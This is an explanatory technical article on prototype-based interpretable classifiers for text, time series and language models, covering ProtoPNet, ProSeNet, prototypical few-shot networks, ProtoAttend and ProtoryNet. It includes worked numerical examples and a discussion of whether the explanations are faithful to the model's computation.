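# Prototype-based classifiers for text, time series and language models

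## Classifying by comparison with examples

A prototype-based classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies each input by comparing it with a small set of reference cases, or prototypes, which it learns from its training data. For example, it might label a restaurant review "negative" because the review resembles known complaints, or identify an irregularity in a heartbeat recording because the recording resembles known beats of that type. The prototypes also serve as the explanation, because a user can look at the complaint that the new review resembled. Researchers developed the method mainly on images and have since extended it to text, time series and language models.

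Prototype-based classifiers use a form of case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by recalling similar old ones. Mechanics do this when they remember another car with the same symptoms, and doctors do it when they remember an earlier patient. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described case-based reasoning as a recent approach to problem solving and learning. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a simple computational version. It stores every training example and gives a new input the label of the closest one. A prototype classifier keeps far fewer examples. In *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained one on about 64,000 short restaurant reviews using 100 prototypes, few enough for a person to read in one sitting.

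### Embeddings and distance

Finding the closest example requires a way to measure distance. Comparing letters works poorly, since "great food" is only one letter away from "great flood" but shares no words with "delicious meal", which is much closer in meaning. An encoder addresses this problem. It is a neural network that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called the input's embedding. These numbers act as coordinates, so every input becomes a point in an embedding space.

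The usual measure of distance between two points is the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. For the points (1.0, 2.0) and (1.3, 1.6), that gives 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Real embeddings have tens or thousands of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

Training adjusts the encoder until inputs of the same class tend to lie near each other, so "similar" means similar in whatever respects helped to separate the classes. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier trained to recognise which of eleven angles a car was pictured from. All eleven prototypes had the same average colour, because colour doesn't help identify the angle. A person looking at a prototype may easily notice a resemblance that the encoder does not use, or miss the one it does.

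### The prototype layer

A prototype, in these models, is itself a vector in the embedding space. The generic classifier computes its answer in five steps:

1. The encoder r turns the input x into an embedding, e = r(x).
2. The prototype layer measures the squared distance from e to each prototype pᵢ, dᵢ² = ‖e − pᵢ‖², and converts it into a similarity, aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²).
3. For each class c, the model multiplies each similarity by a learned class weight w(c, i). The product is that prototype's contribution to the class.
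4. The contributions add up to a class score, z(c) = Σᵢ w(c, i) · aᵢ.
5. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: P(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k)).

The exponential in step 2 gives a similarity of 1 when the embedding and the prototype coincide. The similarity falls to 0.37 at a squared distance of 1 and to 0.02 at a squared distance of 4, so distant prototypes contribute almost nothing to the sum. In their model, ProSeNet, Ming and colleagues also forbid negative class weights. A prototype can therefore only add to a class's score, and a class is rejected only because another class has a higher score.

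Their own illustration is a review reading "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", which the model labels negative. The explanation consists of two prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Class weight (negative) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good food but worst service" | 0.69 | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| "service is really slow" | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

Inverting the exponential gives squared distances of about 0.37 and 1.20. Together the two prototypes give "negative" a score of 1.78. If the score for "positive" were 0.5, softmax would put the probability of "negative" at about 78 percent. The mixed review contributes more than four times as much to the "negative" score as the prototype about slow service, because it is nearer and has a higher class weight.

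The prototype most similar to an input does not always contribute the most to its classification. In another example from Ming and colleagues, a glowing review matches three positive prototypes with similarities of 0.86, 0.68 and 0.50. Their class weights are 1.58, 1.23 and 2.82, so their contributions are 1.36, 0.84 and 1.41, and the least similar prototype contributes the most. The three contributions add up to 3.6, but the printed probability of 1.00 requires a lead of about 5.3 over the other class, so prototypes missing from the display must have supplied the rest.

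### Origins in image recognition

Li and colleagues introduced the prototype layer. They paired the encoder with a decoder, a second network that turns an embedding back into a picture, and displayed each prototype by running its vector through the decoder. On handwritten digits, with 15 prototypes for the ten classes, most decoded images looked like real handwriting. Test accuracy was 99.22 percent, compared with 99.23 percent for an ordinary image network of comparable complexity.

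Their version uses the raw squared distances without converting them into similarities, so a strong link between a prototype and a class appears as a negative weight. For example, the prototype that looks like a zero has a weight of −25.66 for the class "zero", which means the score for that class falls as an input gets further from the prototype. This works, but the reader has to interpret the weights as penalties for dissimilarity. ProSeNet makes the same layer easier to read by using an exponential to turn distances into similarities and keeping the weights non-negative.

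Decoding failed to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs, so *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) dropped the decoder. Its model, ProtoPNet, splits a picture into a 7-by-7 grid of embeddings, compares each prototype with all 49 and keeps the best match. Each prototype represents a part of the bird, such as its head or wing. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scores 3.95 and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.45. Scores can exceed 1 because ProtoPNet uses a logarithmic similarity. With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, the model was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without a prototype layer.

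### Projection and the clustering losses

Without a decoder, something else has to make a prototype visible. The answer is projection, which replaces each prototype vector with the nearest embedding of a real training example:

pᵢ ← argmin ‖e − pᵢ‖, taken over all e in r(X),

where X is the set of training inputs. Chen and colleagues search over patches of images from the prototype's own class, while Ming and colleagues search over whole sequences and repeat the step every four passes through the data. After projection the prototype *is* the embedding of a known example, and the model can show that example. The distance between a prototype vector and the embedding of what the user sees, the faithfulness gap, is then zero. Any further training of the encoder or the prototypes can open it again.

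Moving the prototypes can change predictions. Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified set of class weights, that a correctly classified image keeps its label if the prototypes move little and the right class leads the runner-up by enough. With ten prototypes per class, that lead must exceed 13.8 points, which is large given that the best single match in their worked example, a woodpecker's head, has a similarity of 6.5.

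It helps, then, if prototypes already sit close to real examples before projection. Two extra terms in the training objective see to this, both due to Li and colleagues. In the notation of Ming and colleagues they are:

- Evidence loss: Rₑ = Σᵢ minₓ ‖pᵢ − r(x)‖², which pulls every prototype towards its nearest training example.
- Clustering loss: R꜀ = Σₓ minᵢ ‖r(x) − pᵢ‖², which pulls every training example towards its nearest prototype.

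The evidence and clustering losses have similar formulas but different effects. When Li and colleagues removed the evidence loss from the car model, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real pictures. When they removed the clustering loss, some prototypes became near-copies of each other and the set no longer covered the range of inputs. Neither loss uses class labels, and both would reach zero if every input and every prototype collapsed onto one point, which the ordinary classification loss prevents. ProtoPNet's clustering term does use class labels, counting only prototypes of the example's own class, and a separation term pushes examples away from the prototypes of other classes.

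### Why text is harder

A small step in the embedding space of an image model can correspond to a slightly different picture. But words are discrete, and no word is halfway between "slow" and "rude". If training moves a prototype to a point between the embeddings of two reviews, there may be no review that corresponds to that point.

An embedding can't be read directly back into words, because the encoder only turns text into embeddings. Ming and colleagues decided against a decoder because it might not produce meaningful sequences and would take a lot of computation to train. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) added a prototype layer to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They tried a loss term that trains the network to reconstruct its input, but left it out because it made training unstable. Text models therefore tend to show each prototype as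 training text, using either the example it was projected onto or its nearest neighbours.

It is also hard to decide how much of that text to display. In ProtoPNet, a position in the grid corresponds to a region of the photograph that one can crop and show. Image networks mix in some of a region's surroundings, but a cropped wing still looks like a wing. A modern text encoder gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it, so "slow" in "service is really slow" and "slow" in "slow-cooked lamb" have different embeddings. Printing only the word leaves out part of what the model compared. Showing the whole sentence avoids this, but the reader then has to guess which part mattered.

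Users also need to know which part of the new input matches the prototype. ProtoPNet marks the matching region of a photograph with a heat map. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) built a text classifier with the exp(−d²) similarity and used word scores instead of a heat map. They blanked out one word's embedding at a time and recorded how much the model's output changed. Users saw up to six words whose scores passed a small threshold. In the paper's example film review, no word passed the threshold, so the explanation showed a similar review without indicating what made the two similar.

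### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation can be accurate, convincing or useful without being the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation. If the model did not arrive at its prediction that way, the explanation's persuasiveness makes it more harmful.

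Das and colleagues call their prototype model's explanations "faithful by design" because a linear layer links the prototypes directly to the prediction. This is a good argument about the last steps of the computation, where the prototypes' contributions add up to the score. It does not cover the encoder, which determines the distances to the prototypes, or the text used to represent a prototype vector. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting without evidence that any model is inherently interpretable. Researchers had claimed that attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weigh parts of its input, were interpretable in this way before later studies cast doubt on the claim.

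Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. That degree is hard to measure. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models.

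Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal distinguish forward simulation, in which people predict the output for a new input, from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. They isolate the effect of explanations by comparing how accurately people predict before and after seeing the explanations. They also balance the test items between the model's correct and incorrect predictions, because otherwise a person could score well by answering the question correctly and ignoring the model.

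An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the system and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

Because human studies are expensive, some researchers replace the human participants with a language model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave these simulators only a task description and the class names, without examples or explanations. On several datasets, the simulators still matched more than 70 percent of the classifier's outputs, while always giving the correct label would have matched 50 percent. Adding explanations made little difference. When Poché and colleagues hid the class names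 so that the simulators couldn't rely on them, the highest-scoring "explanation" was one that simply revealed the names.

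## Few-shot prototypical networks and explanatory prototypes

The word "prototype" has two meanings in this field. In the classifiers described so far, a prototype is a reference case that a person can look at. In few-shot learning, where a model has to learn a new class from a handful of examples, a prototype is the average of those examples' embeddings, which nobody needs to look at. Li and colleagues called the word "overloaded" in 2017. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces the text models to few-shot networks, but Ming and colleagues based ProSeNet on the prototype layer of Li and colleagues.

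### Learning a class from a few examples

Suppose a company sorts customer messages by topic and wants to add a topic for which it has only three messages. A large network retrained on three messages would overfit, memorising them without learning what they have in common. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) avoided retraining by teaching an encoder to produce embeddings such that the average of a new class's examples is enough to represent it.

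Training consists of many small practice tasks, or episodes. Each one has five steps:

1. Pick some classes at random from the training data.
2. From each class, draw K labelled examples (the support set) and some further examples to classify (the query set).
3. Embed the support examples and average them within each class k. The average is the prototype: cₖ = (1/K) Σᵢ r(xᵢ).
4. Embed each query as e and turn its squared distances to the prototypes into probabilities: P(k) = exp(−‖e − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖e − cⱼ‖²).
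5. Adjust the encoder so that the correct classes become more probable.

*Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) points out that all of the model's parameters lie in the encoder. Training never adjusts a prototype directly. The model computes each prototype by averaging the encoded support examples of a class, so adding a class after training takes only one more average.

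Snell and colleagues tested prototypical networks on small photographs from classes that were absent from training. The networks chose among five classes, so guessing would give 20 percent accuracy. They reached 49.4 percent with one support example per class and 68.2 percent with five. The best earlier results in their comparison were 43.6 and 60.6 percent.

### A worked example

Imagine an encoder with only two coordinates, and three messages on each of two new topics:

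| Topic | Support embeddings | Prototype (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | (1, 4), (4, 4), (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Delivery | (4, 1), (4, 0), (7, 2) | (5, 1) |

A new message has the embedding (3, 2). Its squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2 to the billing prototype and 4 + 1 = 5 to the delivery prototype. The exponentials are exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−5) = 0.007, so the probability of "billing" is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.007), or about 95 percent. Both prototypes are means, and neither matches the embedding of any of the six messages.

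The same prediction has a second form. Expanding the squared distance gives

−‖e − cₖ‖² = −e·e + 2cₖ·e − cₖ·cₖ.

The term e·e doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining score is wₖ·e + bₖ, with wₖ = 2cₖ and bₖ = −cₖ·cₖ, which is linear in the embedding. For a point (x, y), the billing score is 4x + 6y − 13 and the delivery score is 10x + 2y − 26. At (3, 2), these are 11 and 8. Their difference of 3 equals the difference between the two squared distances, so the probability of billing is again 95 percent. The boundary between the topics is the straight line 6x − 4y = 13, which runs midway between the two means.

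Ordinary neural classifiers also end in a linear layer. Snell and colleagues suspect that linearity does no harm because the encoder can learn all the non-linearity the task needs. But linearity weakens the idea that comparing an input with a class mean is a special, more transparent kind of reasoning, since the same calculation can be written as a weighted sum of coordinates. The exponential in ProSeNet's prototype layer makes it non-linear, so a class with several prototypes can occupy a curved region or several separate ones.

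Squared distance also suits averaging because the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the support examples. The mean is therefore the best single summary of those examples by the measure the classifier uses. Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, does not have this relationship to the mean. Snell and colleagues think this is the main reason it did worse. In one five-example setting, accuracy was 51.5 percent with cosine similarity and 68.2 percent with squared distance.

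### How the two kinds of prototype differ

The final arithmetic can be identical. Li and colleagues describe a special case of their model with one prototype per class, in which each class's score is minus the squared distance to its own prototype. That is the formula in step 4 above. The differences lie in where the vector comes from and what people do with it:

| | Few-shot prototype | Explanatory prototype |
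|---|---|---|
| Origin of the vector | Average of a class's support embeddings | Learned in training, often followed by projection |
| Number per class | One | Often several |
| Match with a real example | Guaranteed only when there is a single support example | Exact after projection, otherwise approximate |
| What the user sees | Nothing, unless someone adds a display | A decoded picture or training text, often with its similarity and class weight |
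| Measure of success | Accuracy on classes absent from training | Accuracy on known classes, and explanations that people can read and that reflect the computation |

The number of prototypes per class affects how much a classifier can explain. Snell and colleagues considered using several for each class, but this would have required an extra step to divide the support examples into groups. One prototype can be enough for accuracy, because the encoder can learn to place very different members of a class close together, but merging them loses information that is useful for explanation. The digit model of Li and colleagues learned three prototypes for "6", which differ in the angle of the digit and the position of its loop. A user can therefore see which style of "6" a new image resembles, which a single average "6" could not show.

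### Few-shot prototypes in language tasks

Few-shot prototypical networks are often used for relation classification, the task of naming the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, such as "place of birth" for a person and a city. The few-shot approach suits this task because new relations often have few labelled sentences. In *Efficient Information Extraction in Few-Shot Relation Classification through Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024), the relations in the test set do not appear in training. The classifier averages the support sentences for each relation and compares a new sentence with each average. It also compares the new sentence with a written description of each relation and adds the two similarities.

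The output shows which relation was nearest and which came second. *Learning to Decouple Relations* (2020) uses the distances during training to help identify the relation that the model is likely to confuse with the right one. But the ranking doesn't show which words in the new sentence mattered, or which support sentences it resembled. The written descriptions are readable, but they define the relations and would be the same for every sentence.

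Prototypes can also be used in prompt-based classification, where a language model receives a text followed by an unfinished sentence such as "This topic is about" and predicts the missing word. A verbalizer then maps words to classes, for example "sports" to the class Sports. Choosing good words by hand requires knowledge of the task. *Prototypical Verbalizer for Prompt-based Few-shot Tuning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the words with one prototype per class. The method converts the language model's internal vector at the blank to 128 numbers and compares the result with each prototype by cosine similarity. Unlike Snell and colleagues, Cui and colleagues learn the prototypes, using a loss that pulls examples towards their own class's prototype and away from the others.

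On a news dataset with four topics and one training example per topic, this verbalizer reached 64.2 percent accuracy. Two other automatic methods reached 41.5 and 49.8 percent, and hand-picked words reached 76.7 percent. With 16 examples per topic, the prototypes (84.5 percent) were nearly as accurate as the hand-picked words (84.7 percent). So the prototypes are a good substitute when nobody has chosen the words, but they are less readable, because a person can understand the word "sports" but not a list of 128 numbers.

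### Showing the example nearest to a mean

Explaining a class mean by displaying the support example closest to it can mislead readers about the model's prediction. In the worked example, the displayed messages would be the billing message at (1, 4) and the delivery message at (4, 1). The new message at (3, 2) has a squared distance of 8 from the billing message and 2 from the delivery message. A reader who compared the three messages, and judged similarity exactly as the encoder does, would expect the answer "delivery", but the model gives "billing" a probability of 95 percent.

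Projection would remove the mismatch, but the probability of "billing" would fall from 95 percent to 0.2 percent. This example is deliberately extreme, and training an encoder to form tight clusters should make such reversals less common. With one support example per class, the problem disappears because the mean is the example itself.

Displaying one example also leaves out the rest of the support set. Koulogeorge and colleagues object that when a text model shows the training example nearest to a learned prototype, that example takes no part in computing the prediction. With a class mean, the displayed example does take part, as one of the K examples averaged, but it has no more weight than the example furthest from the mean. With three or five support examples, a designer could show all of them, which would be a complete account of where the prototype came from, but nobody would read thousands.

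Equal weighting has drawbacks for the classifier too. In *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) predict diagnoses from hospital admission notes, with one prototype per diagnosis. They argue that a mean wrongly treats all documents as equally representative of a class. Their model therefore starts each prototype at the class mean and then adjusts it in training, which took half as many training steps as starting from a random point. To explain a diagnosis, the model shows the training patients nearest to its prototype, and it can also show the furthest ones as atypical cases. Showing both gives a doctor some idea of how much patients with that diagnosis vary.

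A more basic limitation is that, with one prototype per class, every input assigned to a class has the same nearest example. A message about a double charge and one about a pending refund would both get the same billing message as their explanation. That example illustrates the model's "billing" class but provides little information about either prediction.

### ProtoAttend

*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019), designed for images, text and tables, chooses different examples as prototypes for each input. It computes its reference vector from labelled examples, as a few-shot network does, rather than storing a learned one. But it works on known classes and shows people real training examples, as explanatory models do.

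The encoder produces three vectors for each item: a query and a key, which serve to match items with each other, and a value, which serves to classify them. To classify input i, the model compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every candidate example j and converts the results into weights that sum to one:

pᵢⱼ = n(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors and n is a normalising function. It then averages the candidates' values vⱼ using these weights, and a linear layer turns the average into class scores. Because that layer is linear, each example adds its weight times the score that its own value vector would receive. Snell and colleagues give every support example of a class the weight 1/K, whereas ProtoAttend learns which examples deserve weight for each input.

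The choice of n determines whether anyone can read the result. Softmax gives every candidate some weight. An alternative called sparsemax sets most weights to exactly zero. Arık and Pfister compared the two on DBPedia, a set of short encyclopedia descriptions in 14 categories, with 4,096 candidate texts:

| Model | Accuracy | Median number of examples making up 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same encoder without prototypes | 98.25% | – |
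| ProtoAttend with softmax | 98.20% | 225 |
| ProtoAttend with sparsemax | 97.74% | 4 |

Reducing 225 examples to four lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point, which seems reasonable for an explanation that fits on a screen. For a description of a moth from Madagascar, the model selected three other moths, with weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.22. For a high school in Arkansas, it selected schools in Baltimore, Chile and Iran. The selected examples have known labels, so disagreement among them can serve as a warning. The model reduced its error rate to 0.91 percent by declining to classify 3 percent of the DBPedia texts.

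Using real training examples does not by itself make the explanation sensible. Arık and Pfister showed this on pictures of clothing in ten classes. A model trained only to predict correctly from the weighted examples reached 94.2 percent accuracy, but for correctly classified pictures, only about 10 percent of the weight fell on examples of the predicted class, the same as random selection would give. The network had learned to use examples of the wrong classes as a kind of code. They fixed this by also training the same final layer to classify the input's own value vector, and an equal mixture of that vector and the weighted examples. Accuracy stayed at about 94 percent, and the share of weight on examples of the predicted class rose to 93 percent.

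The weights show which examples the model used, but not why it matched them. Arık and Pfister list several reasons the selected examples may look wrong to a person, such as a lack of related candidates. They also found that pushing the model to rely on only one or two examples sometimes made the selection worse.

Arık and Pfister (2020) asked seven people to rate how much an extra picture helped explain the model's prediction for an animal photograph. ProtoAttend's top example scored 4.33 out of 5, a random picture from the predicted class scored 3.97, and a random picture from any class scored 1.33. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing any animal of the predicted class, and choosing the example by attention added the other 0.36 points.

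## Recurrent networks with sequence and sentence prototypes

ProSeNet, the model behind the pizza review, learns one fixed set of prototypes, whereas ProtoAttend selects training examples separately for each input. A person can therefore read all of ProSeNet's prototypes before it classifies anything. Ming and colleagues designed it for sequences, data in which order matters, such as sentences, heartbeats and vehicle fault logs. Its encoder is a recurrent network, the usual choice for text until transformers replaced it.

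### How ProSeNet reads a sequence

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time. After each element it updates a vector, the hidden state, which carries information forward from everything it has processed so far:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the element at step t. A common variety, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), also has gates that control what it stores. In simplified form, each stored number follows the rule

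memoryₜ = keepₜ × memoryₜ₋₁ + writeₜ × newₜ,

where keepₜ and writeₜ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current element and the previous hidden state. If the "keep" gate stays at 0.9, only 35 percent of a stored value remains after ten more words. If it stays at 1, the value survives to the end. An early word can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, and the list of matching prototypes doesn't show which.

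ProSeNet uses the hidden state after the last element as the embedding of the whole sequence, so a 25-word review and each prototype are both single points in the embedding space. The steps after the embedding are easy to follow because each class score is a sum of contributions from the prototypes, and the class weights are never negative.

### Keeping prototypes apart and weights sparse

ProSeNet adds two penalties to the evidence and clustering losses. The first, for diversity, discourages prototypes from crowding together:

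R_div = Σ max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)², summed over all pairs of prototypes.

With a threshold d_min of 2, a pair of prototypes 0.5 apart adds 2.25 to the loss, a pair 1.5 apart adds 0.25, and a pair at least 2 apart adds nothing. The penalty also tends to shorten explanations, because if all prototypes are at least 2 apart, an input that coincides with one has a similarity of at most exp(−4), or about 0.02, to any other.

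The second addition is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute class weights and pushes weights that contribute little to accuracy to zero. This makes the remaining weights easier to interpret. Softmax depends only on differences between class scores, so a prototype with weights of 2.1 for "negative" and 1.9 for "positive" has the same effect on the probabilities as one with weights of 0.2 and 0. The L1 penalty favours the second pair because its sum is smaller, and this pair makes it clearer that the prototype is only weak evidence for "negative".

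The complete training objective is

loss = cross-entropy + λ꜀R꜀ + λₑRₑ + λ_d R_div + λ₁ Σ w(c, i),

where cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss and the λ values set the strength of each penalty. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Sequence Model by Learning Local Prototypes with Adaptation Regularization*, later reran ProSeNet with values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, in that order.

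ProSeNet repeats projection every four epochs (passes through the training data) because the encoder changes between projections. Projection can partly undo the effect of the diversity penalty, since two separate prototypes may have the same nearest sequence. Ming and colleagues can shorten a prototype for display by searching its sub-sequences, but according to *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), the computation needed for training then grows with the square of the sequence length.

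### A prototype of a fault log

ProSeNet also works on sequences that aren't language. A vehicle's on-board software records a trouble code when it detects a fault. Ming and colleagues trained ProSeNet on sequences of these codes, recorded over years, to predict later faults.

Here a prototype is a real vehicle's history, or a shortened version of it. An invented example is "low battery voltage, lost contact with the brake controller, low battery voltage again", with a high class weight for a later electrical fault. A mechanic could compare this history with a new vehicle's log and judge whether the resemblance makes sense.

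Fault codes suit this kind of display better than words in one respect, because each code has a fixed technical meaning. But readers need to know those meanings, and a match between two long histories doesn't show which codes produced it. *ProtoSteer* (2019) describes an interface built on ProSeNet that lets domain experts inspect and revise the prototypes, with case studies on vehicle fault logs and text.

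### The trouble with matching whole reviews

One explanation from the ProSeNet rerun by Ni and colleagues shows how loose a whole-sequence match can be. The input is a positive review praising a business's customer service, food and willingness to modify an order. The three prototypes are about authentic tacos, a family day at an arcade, and a shop that sells bowls with pineapple and mango. Their similarities to the input are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.95, which correspond to squared distances of only 0.01 to 0.05.

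These four reviews are therefore almost the same point in the prototype layer's vector space, though they have little in common except that the customers were happy. This is a reasonable result of training an encoder to separate positive from negative reviews, but it makes the prototypes nearly interchangeable as explanations. Ni and colleagues also object that ProSeNet can't locate the relevant part of the input. They were promoting a rival model, and their version of ProSeNet may differ from that of Ming and colleagues because the original code was not public. But the objection about location applies to any version, because the model compares only one vector per sequence.

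Longer texts make the problem worse. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) gives the example of a ten-sentence review that complains about the wait, praises the food, complains about a waiter and concludes that the meal wasn't worth the money. Any prototype that resembles the whole review will probably also cover several subjects, and the reader has to work out which of them match.

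### ProtoryNet: one prototype per sentence

The solution that Hong and colleagues propose, ProtoryNet, compares sentences instead of whole documents. It classifies a review as follows:

1. Split the review into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.
2. Turn each sentence into an embedding eₜ with a pretrained sentence encoder.
3. Compute the similarity of each sentence to every prototype, sₜₖ = exp(−‖eₜ − pₖ‖ / 10).
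4. Keep the highest similarity for each sentence and set the others to zero. The prototype that remains is the sentence's active prototype.
5. Feed the results into an LSTM in order, one sentence per step. A few further layers turn its output into a prediction.

The order of active prototypes in step 5 is the review's prototype trajectory. If the model has three prototypes and a sentence's similarities to them are 0.82, 0.95 and 0.90, the LSTM receives (0, 0.95, 0). The LSTM receives only the identity of the closest prototype and its similarity to the sentence, not the sentence itself.

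The similarity formula uses the plain distance divided by 10, so similarity declines slowly as distance grows. At a distance of 1, the similarity is 0.90, compared with 0.37 in ProSeNet. The choice of active prototype therefore probably gives the LSTM more information than the exact similarity does.

Training relies on smooth changes, so setting all but the highest similarity to zero makes it difficult. Hong and colleagues approximate this selection by multiplying the similarities by at least a million and applying softmax. A difference of 0.01 between two similarities then becomes at least 10,000, and softmax gives virtually all the weight to the larger one.

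The training objective has three terms. The first is the squared prediction error. The second, the prototypicality loss, is the average distance from each sentence to its nearest prototype, which makes it a sentence-level version of ProSeNet's clustering loss. The third is a diversity loss:

L_div = sigmoid(δ − d),

where d is the distance between the two closest prototypes and δ is the desired minimum. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Unlike ProSeNet's penalty, this one considers only the closest pair, and it doesn't switch off at the threshold. It equals 0.5 when d = δ and still equals 0.27 when d exceeds δ by 1.

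ProtoryNet's prototypes start as real sentences chosen by a clustering algorithm, and the model projects them onto their nearest training sentences every ten epochs. It has no evidence loss to pull each prototype towards a real sentence.

### A review sentence by sentence

After training, Hong and colleagues feed each prototype into the model as if it were a complete one-sentence review. The output, between 0 and 1, is the prototype's sentiment score. One of the negative reviews from Yelp, a review website, produces this trajectory:

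| Sentence in the review | Active prototype | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| "I used to LOVE this place" | "I love this place" | 0.972 |
| "But the service was TERRIBLE" | "Food was terrible" | 0.011 |
| "The woman was so slow and put her FINGER in my food" | "They finally brought my food out and left it…" | 0.027 |
| "I won't be coming back" | "I won't be going back" | 0.011 |

A plot of these scores starts near the top, drops to the bottom and stays there. It shows where the customer's tone changes, which a single match for the whole review would not.

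The individual matches are less convincing. In the first sentence, "used to" implies that the customer no longer loves the restaurant, but the prototype means the opposite. The second match replaces service with food, and the third has no equivalent of the finger. The model gets the answer right because the other three sentences are clearly negative.

A similar problem occurs in a positive review where the customer writes that the restaurant is "pricey but well worth it". The model matches this to a complaint about spending money on bad service, with a score of 0.028. Hong and colleagues interpret the resulting dip as the customer mentioning a negative aspect. The sentence does mention one, but it is favourable overall. The dip accurately shows which prototype the model selected, but it summarises the customer's opinion poorly.

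The Yelp model has only 15 prototypes. Five have sentiment scores of about 0.95 or higher, nine have scores below 0.2, and one has a score of 0.603. A trajectory therefore mostly shows whether each sentence is positive or negative, with some information about its subject.

### Pruning and selecting a single prototype

ProtoryNet reached 15 prototypes by starting with many more and pruning them. In their main demonstration, Hong and colleagues trained a model with 200 prototypes on Amazon product reviews and counted how often each was active on a separate validation set. Ninety-two were never active, while the most active prototype matched more than 40 percent of all sentences.

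They then removed every prototype that was active for less than 0.5 percent of sentences, froze the encoder and the remaining prototypes, and retrained the LSTM and the final layers. This left only 14 prototypes, and accuracy stayed at 0.918. Starting with 100 or 400 prototypes gave a similar pattern. Across all six review datasets, the models needed between 7 and 23 prototypes to match their original accuracy.

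Hong and colleagues suspect that the diversity loss causes the surplus. Once a few prototypes cover the sentences well, the loss pushes the others into regions far from any sentence. Fourteen prototypes are easier to check than 200, but in all six datasets reviews are labelled only as positive or negative, and such heavy pruning might not work for a task with many topics. The popularity of one prototype also implies that very different sentences receive the same explanation.

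Limiting each sentence to one prototype lowers accuracy only slightly. When the LSTM received the similarities to all prototypes, accuracy was about 0.75 points higher on average, with differences ranging from 0.2 points on Yelp to 1.5 points on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. The limit seems well worth this loss because, for a ten-sentence review and 200 prototypes, it reduces the explanation from 2,000 similarities to ten.

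The choice between sentence and document prototypes depends on text length. On Yelp reviews of fewer than 25 words, ProSeNet was more accurate than a ProtoryNet whose sentence encoder stayed fixed during training (0.943 against 0.863). On longer reviews, ProtoryNet was more accurate (0.949 against 0.931). This fits the argument for sentence prototypes, since a very short review often has no trajectory from sentence to sentence to follow.

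### Replacing the LSTM

Hong and colleagues also tested whether a simpler model could replace the LSTM in combining the sentences. They represented each review by the sentiment scores of its active prototypes and tried three alternatives: a threshold on the average score, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the scores), and a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests).

| Dataset | ProtoryNet with LSTM | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Average |
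|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.962 | 0.923 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Hotels | 0.961 | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.896 |
| Steam games | 0.924 | 0.790 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Amazon | 0.918 | 0.878 | 0.808 | 0.559 |
| IMDB films | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.602 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.881 | 0.796 | 0.671 | 0.501 |

The LSTM outperformed logistic regression and the decision tree on every dataset. Its lead over the better of the two was 3.9 points on Yelp and 10.9 on Steam. Hong and colleagues conclude that it matters where sentiments appear in a review. This is plausible, since "The food was great, but I got ill" and "I got ill, but the food was great" have the same average sentiment but suggest different conclusions.

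However, the simpler models differed from the LSTM in more than their treatment of order. They received one sentiment score per sentence, whereas the LSTM also received the active prototype's identity and similarity. Logistic regression and the decision tree also used only the first ten sentences, and many film reviews are longer. The results don't show how much of the loss comes from each difference. A fairer test of order would give the simpler models the same prototype identities and similarities as the LSTM.

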